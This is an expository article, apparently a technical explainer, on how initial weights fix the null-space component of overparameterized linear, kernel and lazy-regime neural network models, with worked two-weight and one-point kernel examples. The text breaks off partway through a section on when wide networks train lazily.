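# How Initialization Fixes What Training Data Leave Undetermined in Linear, Kernel and Neural Network Models

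## Background: fitting data with more parameters than examples

Supervised machine learning fits a function to examples. Each example pairs an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, with a target, such as 1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat". The function has adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training changes them until the outputs on the training inputs match the targets. Initialization sets the weights before training starts. Neural networks usually start with random weights. The goal of training is generalization, meaning accurate outputs on inputs outside the training set.

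An overparameterized model has more adjustable parameters than training examples, so many parameter settings, called interpolating solutions, fit the data exactly. Large neural networks are often overparameterized. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) gives the example of VGG, an image-recognition network with 155 million parameters that generalizes well after training on 1.2 million images. Interpolating solutions can differ on inputs outside the training set, and a training run ends at only one of them. For linear models, and for very wide networks that behave like linear models, the effect of initialization is known exactly. The trained function is the initial function plus the smallest correction that fits the data. It is harder to determine how much of this holds for networks that build their own internal representations.

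### Linear models and gradient descent

A linear model has $p$ weights, which form a vector $w$. Its output on an input $x$ with $p$ coordinates is the inner product $w \cdot x$, the sum of each weight times the matching coordinate. Given $n$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and targets $y_i$, the squared loss is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2,$$

which equals zero exactly when $w$ is an interpolating solution.

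Gradient descent starts from initial weights $w_0$ and repeatedly applies the update $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number, so each update moves the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient from a few examples at a time. As $\eta$ shrinks toward zero, the steps approach a smooth path that satisfies the differential equation $dw/dt = -\nabla L(w)$. This continuous-time version is called gradient flow. Theorists like it because they can often solve the equation exactly, and gradient descent with a small learning rate stays close to the solution.

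The loss is zero when the weight vector $w$ satisfies $n$ equations, $w \cdot x_i = y_i$, in $p$ unknowns. If $p$ is larger than $n$ and no training input is a weighted sum of the others, each equation removes one dimension from the set of possible weight vectors, leaving a set of solutions of dimension $p - n$. This set is flat, like a line or a plane, because the difference between any two solutions $w$ and $w'$ satisfies $(w - w') \cdot x_i = 0$ for every training input, and adding any vector with this property to a solution gives another solution.

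### One training point in a plane

Suppose a linear model has two weights and a single training example, with input $(1, 2)$ and target 5. The interpolating solutions are the weight vectors with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, which form a line in the plane of weights. This line includes $(1, 2)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(5, 0)$.

The data span is the set of all weighted sums of the training inputs. For the single input $(1, 2)$, it is the line through the origin and that point. The null space consists of the weight directions orthogonal to the data span, here the multiples of $(2, -1)$. In general, the data span has dimension $n$ and the null space has dimension $p - n$, again assuming that no training input is a weighted sum of the others.

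The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The projection of a vector onto the data span is the point in the data span nearest to it. The projection of $(3, 1)$ is $(1, 2)$, and the remainder, $(2, -1)$, lies in the null space. Every weight vector is the sum of a part in the data span and a part in the null space, and only the part in the data span affects the training predictions. Among the interpolating solutions, $(1, 2)$ has the smallest norm, about 2.24, because its null-space part is zero. The norms of $(3, 1)$ and $(5, 0)$ are about 3.16 and 5.

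On a new input, $(1, 0)$, the three solutions give the outputs 1, 3 and 5. On $(2, 4)$, which is twice the training input, all three give 10. For a linear model, an input is "away from the data" to the extent that it has a component in the null space. The data determine the predictions only on inputs in the data span.

### Features, kernels and networks

A model can be linear in its weights without being linear in its input. Such a model computes fixed functions of the input, called features, and outputs a weighted sum of them. For a single number $x$, the features might be $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$. Everything above still holds with feature vectors in place of inputs, so the data span is now the set of weighted sums of the training examples' feature vectors.

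A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns the inner product of their feature vectors, which serves as a measure of their similarity. Often a direct formula gives this value without computing the features, even when there are infinitely many. The common Gaussian kernel, for instance, depends only on the distance between the two inputs and falls off quickly as that distance grows. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of the kernel values between the new input and each training input, using one coefficient for each of the $n$ training examples. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) explains that exactly one function of this form interpolates the data, and that its coefficients can be found by solving $n$ linear equations. This function also has the smallest norm of all interpolating functions in a space associated with the kernel. For many kernels, functions with a small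 norm in that space tend to be smooth.

A neural network's features change during training. *Neural Network Approximation* (DeVore, Hanin and Petrova, 2020) describes the network as layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias), and applies an activation function. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer is a plain weighted sum, so the outputs of the layer before it act as features, and training changes the weights that produce them. Even a small network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters.

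Neural networks add two complications. First, different parameter settings can produce the same function, as DeVore and colleagues note. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling the weights and bias that go into a neuron and halving the weight that comes out of it leaves the output unchanged for every input. Some directions in weight space therefore don't affect the output for any input, while others affect it only away from the training data. Second, the $n$ equations in $p$ unknowns for an exact fit are no longer linear. Krogh and Hertz pointed out in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (1991) that the solutions then form a set of dimension at least $p - n$, which is most probably curved and may have several disconnected pieces. Each point in this set still has a null space, but its directions can change from point to point.

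### What settles the choice

Every interpolating solution has zero training loss, so the loss cannot determine which one a training run reaches. Krogh and Hertz note that, in the linear case, the training set contains no information that would help to choose. The choice may depend on the starting point, the training rule, explicit regularization and the architecture. In the plane, each of these can change the prediction at $(1, 0)$.

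Gradient descent from $(0, 0)$ ends at $(1, 2)$ because every step is a multiple of the training input. From $(2, -1)$, where the model also outputs 0 on the training input, the same steps end at $(3, 1)$. The prediction at $(1, 0)$ is then 3 instead of 1, and further training does not change it.

A different training rule might use only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, so both weights change at the same speed. Starting from the origin, the weights move along the direction $(1, 1)$ and meet the line of solutions at $(5/3, 5/3)$, which gives a prediction of 5/3.

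Explicit regularization adds a term to the loss that penalizes some settings of the weights more than others. The standard example is weight decay, which penalizes the squared norm of the weights. Krogh and Hertz showed that with weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the null-space part of the weights, which otherwise stays constant, shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$ over training time $t$. For any positive $\lambda$, this part eventually disappears, and in the limit of very weak decay the weights end at the smallest interpolating solution, $(1, 2)$, wherever they started.

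Architecture matters because it determines the features, and the features determine which solution is smallest. Halving the second coordinate before it enters the model does not change the set of functions the model can represent, but it changes the training input to $(1, 1)$, the smallest solution to $(2.5, 2.5)$, and the prediction at $(1, 0)$ to 2.5.

In linear models, the curvature of the loss surface cannot distinguish good solutions from bad ones, which is another popular explanation of generalization. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) observed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that the curvature of a linear model's loss is the same at all interpolating solutions.

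### Where the question came from

In 1956 Roger Penrose used the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse of a matrix that has none, to describe the best approximate solution of a linear matrix equation. When a linear system has many exact solutions, the pseudoinverse gives the one with the smallest norm. Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973), in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, applied Penrose's result to associative memories, linear systems that return a stored pattern when they receive the matching cue. Their general solution is the sum of the pseudoinverse solution and an arbitrary matrix restricted to the directions orthogonal to all the cues. They then set the arbitrary matrix to zero, which is a natural choice when an engineer computes the memory by formula. A learning process that starts from random weights has no such step, so the starting weights determine the arbitrary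 term.

Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace the pseudoinverse through the later literature on learning. In 1989 Vallet and colleagues found experimentally that its test error peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of parameters and falls on either side, and Opper and colleagues derived a version of this result in 1990. So some researchers knew that a linear model with more parameters than examples could predict better than one with equal numbers of each. But the wider expectation was that networks with fewer examples than weights would not generalize well. Krogh and Hertz argued this and cited the folklore of the field in support. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman, whom Belkin quotes, asked why heavily parameterized networks do not overfit. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) also dates the puzzle to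 the 1990s and credits Zhang and colleagues with sharpening it.

They replaced the labels of CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, with random ones and trained standard networks on the result without changing any settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and no explicit regularization, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test images. Neither the size of the network nor its ability to fit the training set can therefore explain why it generalizes in one case and not the other. Explicit regularization does not explain the difference either, since adding weight decay and random cropping of the images raised test accuracy only to 89.05%. On the much larger ImageNet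 dataset, removing all explicit regularization lowered test accuracy more, by about 18 percentage points, but the network still classified 59.80% of test images correctly among 1,000 classes.

Zhang and colleagues also studied linear models. SGD started from zero weights keeps the weights in the span of the data, so if it fits the data, it ends at the interpolating solution with the smallest norm, which is the pseudoinverse solution. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, solving the corresponding kernel equations exactly, with no regularization, gave a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. A smaller norm therefore does not reliably mean better generalization, and they called the idea "only a very small piece of the generalization story". This is a fair objection to using the norm to predict test error,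 but a weaker one to the claim about where training ends, because preprocessing changes the features, and norms under different features are in different units.

Experiments by Belkin's group showed that kernel machines that fit noisy labels exactly can still predict almost as well as the best possible classifier, even when 80% of the labels are corrupted. Kernel machines therefore share this behavior with deep networks, and they are a useful model for studying it because their equations can be solved.

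Starting at zero is convenient for a linear model but does not work for a network with hidden layers. If every weight and bias of a ReLU network is zero, the gradient is zero for everything except the output bias, so training changes only that bias. Networks therefore need nonzero starting weights, which in practice are random. Advani and Saxe included random starting weights in their analysis of linear models and found what they called a "frozen subspace", in which no learning occurs and the initial weights can affect generalization however long training lasts. They concluded that when parameters outnumber examples, low test error requires small initial weights.

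### Lazy training and feature learning

Whether this conclusion applies to a real network depends on how far its weights move during training. In the lazy regime, they move so little that the network behaves like a linear model in its parameters. Its neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output at another, stays nearly constant. The output can still change a lot because a very wide network adds up the effects of many tiny weight changes. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that fine-tuning of language models happens close to this regime.

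In the feature-learning, or rich, regime, the hidden representations change substantially, and the kernel changes with them. Simon and colleagues compare this to a force large enough to rearrange a material's internal structure, and the other regime to a smaller force that stretches the material, which then springs back. Networks of the same size can be in either regime. In an experiment they reproduce, the weights of a network with 200 hidden neurons stayed close to their initial values when its output was multiplied by 30, but grew and clustered around the directions used by the target function when the multiplier was 0.1.

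## Linear least squares: why the untouched weights never move

For a linear model with squared loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i.$$

The number in parentheses is the residual, the amount by which the output on example $i$ overshoots its target. Residuals change during training, but each only scales its own training input, so every gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs and lies in the data span.

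Now take any direction $v$ in the null space. By definition $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for every training input, so $v \cdot \nabla L(w) = 0$ whatever the weights are, and the update rule gives

$$v \cdot w_{t+1} = v \cdot w_t - \eta\, v \cdot \nabla L(w_t) = v \cdot w_t.$$

Gradient descent never changes the projection of the weights onto the null space. DeVore and colleagues derive this from the loss. Moving the weights along a vector $v$ in the null space changes no training prediction, so the loss is constant in that direction and its gradient has no component along $v$.

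This part of the initial weights is the frozen component. Advani and Saxe note that all the individual weights typically still change, and that the frozen directions only become visible after a rotation of the coordinates.

### Where training ends

To find the end point, stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, and put the targets in a vector $y$. The outputs on the training set are then $Xw$, and the gradient is $X^T(Xw - y)$. Since each step adds some weighted sum of the inputs, the weights at any time have the form $w_0 + X^T c$, where the vector $c$ has one coefficient per example. If training ends at an interpolating solution, the final coefficients satisfy $X(w_0 + X^T c) = y$, or

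$$XX^T c = y - Xw_0.$$

The matrix $XX^T$ contains the inner products between pairs of training inputs. It has an inverse as long as no training input is a weighted sum of the others. The equation then has exactly one solution for $c$, and the final weights are

$$w_\infty = w_0 + X^T(XX^T)^{-1}(y - Xw_0).$$

This takes for granted that training reaches zero loss. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, give a short argument that it does. The vector of residuals $r_t = Xw_t - y$ obeys

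$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta XX^T)\, r_t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Let $\lVert X \rVert$ be the largest factor by which $X$ can stretch a vector. With a learning rate of at most $1/\lVert X \rVert^2$, every step shrinks the residuals by at least a fixed fraction, so they approach zero geometrically.

Collecting the terms that contain $w_0$ gives a second form of the result:

$$w_\infty = X^T(XX^T)^{-1}y + P_\perp w_0, \qquad P_\perp = I - X^T(XX^T)^{-1}X.$$

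The matrix $P_\perp$ projects onto the null space. The first term is the pseudoinverse solution, which depends only on the data. The second is the frozen component, which takes the place of Kohonen and Ruohonen's arbitrary term. If $w_0$ lies in the data span, the second term is zero, so Zhang and colleagues' result for a zero start extends to any start in the span, as Belkin shows.

The end point is also the interpolating solution closest to the start. Wu, Braverman and colleagues (2020), in *Direction Matters*, prove this with Pythagoras' theorem. Let $P = I - P_\perp$ be the projection onto the data span. For any interpolating solution $w$,

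$$\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2 = \lVert Pw - Pw_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert P_\perp w - P_\perp w_0 \rVert^2.$$

The data determine $Pw$, so the first term on the right is the same for all interpolating solutions. The second term is zero only for the solution that keeps the null-space part of $w_0$, and gradient descent converges to this solution. The difference $w_\infty - w_0$ is therefore the minimum-norm correction. Much of the literature instead uses the term "minimum-norm bias", as Wu and colleagues remark, because it usually assumes that $w_0 = 0$.

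On its own, the theorem does not limit what the trained model can be. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) points out that varying the starting weights $w_0$ yields every interpolating linear model. Any solution, however bad its predictions, is the closest one to some starting point, such as itself. Drawing a conclusion about generalization from the theorem therefore also requires some knowledge of $w_0$.

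### An example with two weights

Suppose there is a single training input $(1, 1)$ with target 2, and the initial weight vector is $w_0 = (3, 1)$. The interpolating solutions are the weight vectors whose coordinates sum to 2, and the null space consists of the multiples of $(1, -1)$.

The initial output is 4, so the residual is 2 and the gradient is $(2, 2)$. With a learning rate of 0.25, the first three steps move the weights to $(2.5, 0.5)$, $(2.25, 0.25)$ and $(2.125, 0.125)$. The residual halves at each step, and the weights approach $(2, 0)$. The formula gives the same result, since the output has to change by $-2$ and the squared norm of the input is 2, which makes the correction $-1$ times $(1, 1)$.

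Both weights have fallen by 1, and the difference between them is still 2. This difference is the model's output on the input $(1, -1)$, so the prediction there is 2 both before and after training. A run that starts from zero ends with weights $(1, 1)$ and predicts 0 on $(1, -1)$. Both runs fit the training example exactly.

Most new inputs have one component in the data span and another in the null space. The input $(1, 0)$, for example, is half of $(1, 1)$ plus half of $(1, -1)$. On this input, the output falls from 3 to 2 in the first run and rises from 0 to 1 in the second. Training has reduced the difference between the two runs from 3 to 1, and further training can't reduce it.

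### Minibatches, momentum and other losses

The proof requires only that each update be a weighted sum of training inputs and that training end at an interpolating solution. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses this to extend the result well beyond plain gradient descent on the squared loss.

In SGD, the gradient from a few examples is still a weighted sum of training inputs, with a coefficient of zero for each example left out. The learning rate may also change from step to step. For SGD on one example at a time, *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) derives an exact identity. Let $x_i$ be the input used at step $i$, and $e_i$ the error on it just before that step. Then after $T$ steps, every interpolating solution $w$ satisfies

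$$\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2 = \lVert w - w_T \rVert^2 + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{T} \left(2 - \eta \lVert x_i \rVert^2\right) e_i^2.$$

The sum on the right does not contain $w$, so training reduces the squared distance to every interpolating solution by the same amount, and the solution nearest at the start stays nearest throughout. When the weights converge to an interpolating solution, their distance to it is zero, so it must be the one that was nearest at the start. In the two-weight example, the squared distance to $(2, 0)$ falls from 2 to 0, and the squared distance to $(1, 1)$ from 4 to 2.

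Momentum adds a multiple of the previous update to each new gradient step. The first update lies in the data span, so every later update does too. Gunasekar and colleagues state the momentum result only for a start at zero, but this induction concerns the displacement $w_t - w_0$, so it works from any start.

Other losses change only the coefficients. For any differentiable loss $\ell$ on the output, the chain rule gives

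$$\nabla L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell'(w \cdot x_i, y_i)\, x_i,$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative with respect to the output. Suppose that $\ell$ has its only minimum where the output equals the target. The Huber loss, which grows linearly instead of quadratically for large errors, is one example. Then Gunasekar and colleagues observe that the set of solutions is also the same as for the squared loss. If the minimum is at some other finite output, that output replaces $y_i$ in the formula for $w_\infty$. Two runs that start from the same weights and fit the same targets exactly therefore end at identical weights, even if they differ in loss, batch size, learning rate and momentum.

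These choices can still matter for a run that stops early. Wu and colleagues compared gradient descent with SGD at a moderate learning rate that later decreases. SGD made its final approach to the solution along the directions in which the training inputs are largest, while gradient descent did so along those in which they are smallest. When they stopped training early, SGD was nearly optimal and gradient descent was not. But the two runs differ only within the data span, and the frozen component is the same at every step of both.

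The proof does not cover some common methods. Weight decay and Adam can produce updates outside the data span, and the cross-entropy loss has no finite minimizer, so the weights never converge.

### Training in several stages

The derivation does not require random starting weights. If the weights come from an earlier training run, their component in the null space of the new data stays unchanged.

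*Theory of Deep Learning III* (Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2018) considers adding a small random perturbation to the trained weights and then training again. Gradient descent reverses the part of the perturbation that lies in the data span and leaves the rest. Over $m$ rounds, the null-space part of the weights takes a random walk and moves a distance roughly proportional to $\sqrt{m}$ from its original position. The training loss returns to zero each time, so it does not reveal the drift.

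They tried something similar with a five-layer convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 images, adding noise to all layers after every 100 passes through the data. The training loss kept returning to its earlier level, while the norm of the weights and the test loss rose. This network is nonlinear and they trained it with cross-entropy, so the experiment is only an analogy for the linear result.

In continual learning, a model trains on one task after another, starting each task from the weights the previous one left. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) treats each stage as a projection, which moves the current weights to the nearest point in the new task's solution set. Suppose the model in the example has reached $(2, 0)$ and now trains only on the input $(1, -1)$ with target 0. It ends at $(1, 1)$, which still fits the first task because the two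 inputs are orthogonal. If the second task is the input $(1, 0)$ with target 1, training ends at $(1, 0)$, and the output on the first task's input drops from 2 to 1. The weights $(1, 1)$ would have fitted both tasks, but $(1, 0)$ is closer to $(2, 0)$.

The 2022 paper constructs sequences of tasks that make this forgetting as bad as possible. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) still uses the projection picture to bound forgetting when tasks arrive in random order.

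### The error on a new input

Suppose that a linear rule with true weights $w^*$ generates the targets, so that $y = Xw^* + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a vector of noise. Substituting this into the formula for the final weights gives

$$w_\infty - w^* = X^T(XX^T)^{-1}\varepsilon + P_\perp(w_0 - w^*).$$

A new input $x$ is the sum of a part $x_\parallel$ in the data span and a part $x_\perp$ in the null space. The error of the prediction, measured against the true rule, splits in the same way:

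$$x \cdot w_\infty - x \cdot w^* = x_\parallel \cdot X^T(XX^T)^{-1}\varepsilon \;+\; x_\perp \cdot (w_0 - w^*).$$

The first part comes from fitting noisy targets and does not depend on the initial weights. The second part is the inner product of the input's null-space component with the difference between the initial and true weights. It does not depend on the noise, and training does not change it.

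In the two-weight example, let the true weights be $(1, 1)$. The run from $(3, 1)$ ends at $(2, 0)$, and on an input $(1 + s, 1 - s)$ these weights predict $2 + 2s$, where the correct value is 2. The error is $2s$, so it is zero at the training input $(1, 1)$ and grows as the input moves along the null space. On a test set of inputs close to $(1, 1)$, the error would be small and easy to miss.

If the true weights are $(2, 0)$ instead, the run from $(3, 1)$ predicts every input correctly and the run from zero does not, though both fit the single training example. Starting at zero is therefore a good choice only if nothing is known about the direction of $w^*$, in which case a random start adds an unrelated error.

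Sometimes we know something about $w^*$ before training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) studies a model that has learned one linear rule perfectly and then trains on a few examples of a second, so $w_0 - w^*$ is the difference between the two rules. If the two rules are similar, starting from the pretrained weights leaves a smaller error in the null space than starting from zero.

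Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, work out the average error for a start at zero when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. If the true rule stays the same, the expected squared error, beyond the noise in the test targets themselves, is the sum of two terms. One is the effect of fitting noise. The other is

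$$(P_\perp w^*)^T\, \Sigma_{\text{test}}\, (P_\perp w^*),$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ is the covariance matrix of the test inputs, which gives their variance in each direction. For a nonzero start, $w^* - w_0$ takes the place of $w^*$, because training from $w_0$ is equivalent to training from zero on the targets $y - Xw_0$. The trained weights are the same in both distributions, but a shift can move the variance of the inputs toward directions in which the weights are wrong.

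A shift in the test inputs can also lower the error. Mallinar and colleagues call such a shift "beneficial" and one that raises the error "malignant." They found that blurring real test images was beneficial for minimum-norm models and that adding noise to them was malignant. A plausible reason is that noise adds variance in every direction, including those in which the training images hardly vary, while blur removes fine detail. These results don't isolate the effect of the untouched weights, though, because the error from fitting noisy targets also depends on the variance of the test inputs.

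### How much the initial weights cost on average

Advani and Saxe calculated the size of this error for a typical problem. A linear "teacher" generates the targets, and a linear "student" learns from them by gradient flow. The teacher's $p$ weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$. The student's starting weights are random in the same way, with variance $(\sigma_w^0)^2$, and each target contains noise of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. Each input has $p$ independent Gaussian coordinates with variance $1/p$, so its norm is about one. The number of examples $n$ and the number of weights $p$ are both very large, and their ratio $\alpha = n/p$ is fixed.

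The solution treats one direction at a time. The matrix $X^TX$ has $p$ orthogonal eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the stretching factor. It measures how much the training inputs extend along direction $i$, and it is zero exactly when that direction lies in the null space. Write $z_i$ for the student's weight along direction $i$ and $\bar z_i$ for the teacher's. Then

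$$\tau \frac{dz_i}{dt} = \lambda_i(\bar z_i - z_i) + \sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\tilde\epsilon_i,$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale and $\tilde\epsilon_i$ is the part of the target noise that affects this direction. No other direction appears in the equation, so they could solve each one separately:

$$\bar z_i - z_i(t) = \left(\bar z_i - z_i(0)\right)e^{-\lambda_i t/\tau} - \frac{\tilde\epsilon_i}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda_i t/\tau}\right).$$

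The first term is the initial gap between student and teacher, which decays at a rate set by the eigenvalue. The second is the noise the student has fitted, which grows toward a limit and adds the most error where the eigenvalue is small. If $\lambda_i = 0$, the right side of the differential equation is zero and $z_i$ stays at its initial value. These directions make up the frozen subspace. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the $n$ training inputs span only $n$ of the $p$ dimensions, so a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the directions is frozen.

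Because the teacher's weights and the student's starting weights are independent, the average squared gap in each direction is the sum of their variances. Without noise, long training closes the gap in every other direction and leaves it unchanged in the frozen ones. For weak noise and $\alpha$ below 1, the average squared error on a new example is approximately

$$E_g \approx \left((\sigma_w^0)^2 + \sigma_w^2\right)(1 - \alpha) + \sigma_\epsilon^2.$$

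The last term is the noise in the new target, which no model can predict. To include noise in the calculation, Advani and Saxe used optimal L2 regularization to approximate stopping training at the best moment. They found the two within 3 percent of each other for small starting weights but not for large ones. The first term of the formula does not depend on this approximation, since it follows from the solution for each direction.

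With half as many examples as parameters, $\sigma_w = 1$ and no noise, a student that starts from zero ends with an error of 0.5. A student whose starting weights have unit variance ends with an error of 1.0. A model that outputs zero for every input, without any training, also has an error of 1.0. Training has halved the second student's error from 2.0, and the student has still gained nothing over a model that ignores its input. The formula gives the following errors for other cases, again with $\sigma_w = 1$ and no noise:

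| Examples per parameter ($\alpha$) | Start at zero | Starting variance 1 | Starting variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The effect of the starting weights disappears when data are plentiful. For $\alpha$ above 1, the training inputs span every direction, and the error is approximately $\sigma_\epsilon^2\,\alpha/(\alpha - 1)$, which does not contain $\sigma_w^0$. Advani and Saxe compare this to the fading influence of a prior belief after many observations. At exactly $\alpha = 1$ the starting weights still matter, and the error is approximately

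$$\sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{(\sigma_w^0)^2 + \sigma_w^2} + \sigma_\epsilon^2.$$

In this case no substantial fraction of the directions is frozen, but some have extremely small eigenvalues. Training long enough to erase the initial weights along these directions would also fit a lot of noise, so the best time to stop is before those weights are fully erased.

Directions with small eigenvalues are learned so slowly that they can look frozen. A direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 still has 37% of its initial gap at time $100\tau$. The theorem guarantees that the gap will eventually close, but an ordinary training run may end before it does.

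Simulations with 300 weights agreed closely with the theory at $\alpha = 1/2$, 1 and 2. Those students started from zero, so the comparison did not test the $(\sigma_w^0)^2$ term, although that term enters the calculation in the same way as $\sigma_w^2$. A larger caveat is that the inputs in this setup vary equally in all directions, so a new input has on average a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of its squared norm in the null space. If real inputs vary mostly along a few directions, even a small training set will cover those, and the frozen component will add less error on new inputs of the same kind. It can still add a large error on inputs that vary in other directions.

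The same algebra covers a network with a fixed, random first layer, because the output is linear in the weights that training changes. Advani and Saxe trained student networks of this kind on 300 examples from a teacher with 30 ReLU neurons, with as much noise as signal in the targets. Their largest student had 16,326 hidden neurons, so at least 16,026 directions in its output weights were frozen. Making the student larger adds frozen directions, but training can never change more than 300 directions. With small starting weights and training stopped at the best moment, the largest student had the lowest test error of all the sizes they tried. When they trained for much longer, the best student had only about 60 hidden neurons. With nearly noise-free targets, the largest students generalized well even without early stopping.

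## Kernel models and lazy networks: the initial function plus a correction

Let $\theta$ be the vector of all the parameters of a neural network and $\theta_0$ its value before training. In the lazy regime, the parameters move so little that the output stays close to its first-order Taylor expansion,

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f_0(x) + \phi(x)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0), \qquad \phi(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

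Here $f_0$ is the initial function, which the network computes before training, and $\phi(x)$ lists how strongly the output at $x$ responds to each parameter. These responses keep their initial values in the expansion, so they act as fixed features.

To fit example $i$, the displacement $\theta - \theta_0$ has to satisfy $\phi(x_i)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0) = y_i - f_0(x_i)$. This is ordinary linear least squares with $\phi(x_i)$ as the inputs and the initial errors as the targets. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call it a "kernel method with an offset". The displacement starts at zero, so gradient descent ends at the smallest one that fits:

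$$\theta_\infty - \theta_0 = \Phi^T(\Phi\Phi^T)^{-1}(y - f_0(X)).$$

The rows of $\Phi$ are the feature vectors of the training examples, and $f_0(X)$ is the list of initial outputs on the training inputs. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two feature vectors, $K(x,x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$. Multiplying the displacement by $\phi(x)$ and adding $f_0(x)$ gives the trained function:

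$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,(y - f_0(X)).$$

$K(X,X)$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, which must be invertible, and $K(x,X)$ is the row of kernel values between $x$ and each training input. The second term is the minimum-norm function in the kernel's space that corrects the initial function's errors on the training data. The initial function doesn't have to belong to that space.

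### Stopping at a finite time

Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the output at any input changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = -K(x,X)\,(f_t(X) - y).$$

On the training inputs, the residual $r_t = f_t(X) - y$ therefore satisfies $dr_t/dt = -K(X,X)\,r_t$, with the solution $r_t = e^{-K(X,X)t}\,r_0$. The matrix exponential shrinks the residual along each eigenvector of $K(X,X)$ by the factor $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Putting this back into the equation for $f_t(x)$ and integrating from 0 to $t$ gives

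$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-K(X,X)t}\right)(y - f_0(X)).$$

At $t = 0$ this is the initial function, and as $t$ grows it approaches $f_\infty$. For gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the matrix $(I - \eta K(X,X))^s$ replaces the exponential after $s$ steps. If training stops early, part of the initial function remains even on the training inputs, mostly along eigenvectors of $K(X,X)$ with small eigenvalues.

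### The null space as a set of functions

The terms that contain $f_0$ can also go together:

$$f_\infty(x) = K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y + \left[f_0(x) - K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)\right].$$

The bracketed term corresponds to $P_\perp w_0$ in the linear model. The null space here consists of the functions that are zero at every training input, and the bracketed term is one of them.

Suppose two models have the same kernel and their initial functions differ by such a function $g$. They make the same errors on the training set before training, so training adds the same correction to both, and afterward they still differ by exactly $g$. The data do not limit how large $g$ is between the training points or beyond them.

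### One training point, two kernels

Take the kernel $K(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, the initial function $f_0(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x$ and a single training example with input 0 and target 1. The initial error is 0.8 and $K(0,0) = 1$, so the trained function is

$$f_\infty(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x + 0.8\,e^{-x^2/2}.$$

At $x = 0$ the trained model predicts the target, 1. At $x = 3$ the kernel has fallen to about 0.011, and the model predicts about 1.709, compared with 1.7 before training. A model with the same kernel that starts from the zero function predicts about 0.011 there. Initialization therefore determines almost all of the trained model's prediction at $x = 3$, even though the model fits its data perfectly.

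The kernel $1 + xx'$ corresponds to a straight-line model with the features 1 and $x$. Its value between the training input 0 and any $x$ is 1, so the correction is 0.8 everywhere instead of fading with distance from 0. Training changes the intercept but not the slope, giving the function $1 + 0.5x$, which predicts 2.5 at $x = 3$.

Suppose we add a second training example, with input 1 and target 2. Two points determine a line, so the straight-line model now predicts 4 at $x = 3$ whatever line it started from. The model with the Gaussian kernel predicts about 1.87 there, still close to its initial 1.7. How much the initial function affects the predictions therefore depends on the kernel as well as the amount of data.

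### When a network is lazy

The formula is exact for the linearized model. A real network follows it only if its features hardly change while the loss falls. One way to arrange this is to make the network very wide. Consider a hidden layer of $m$ neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(b_j\cdot x),$$

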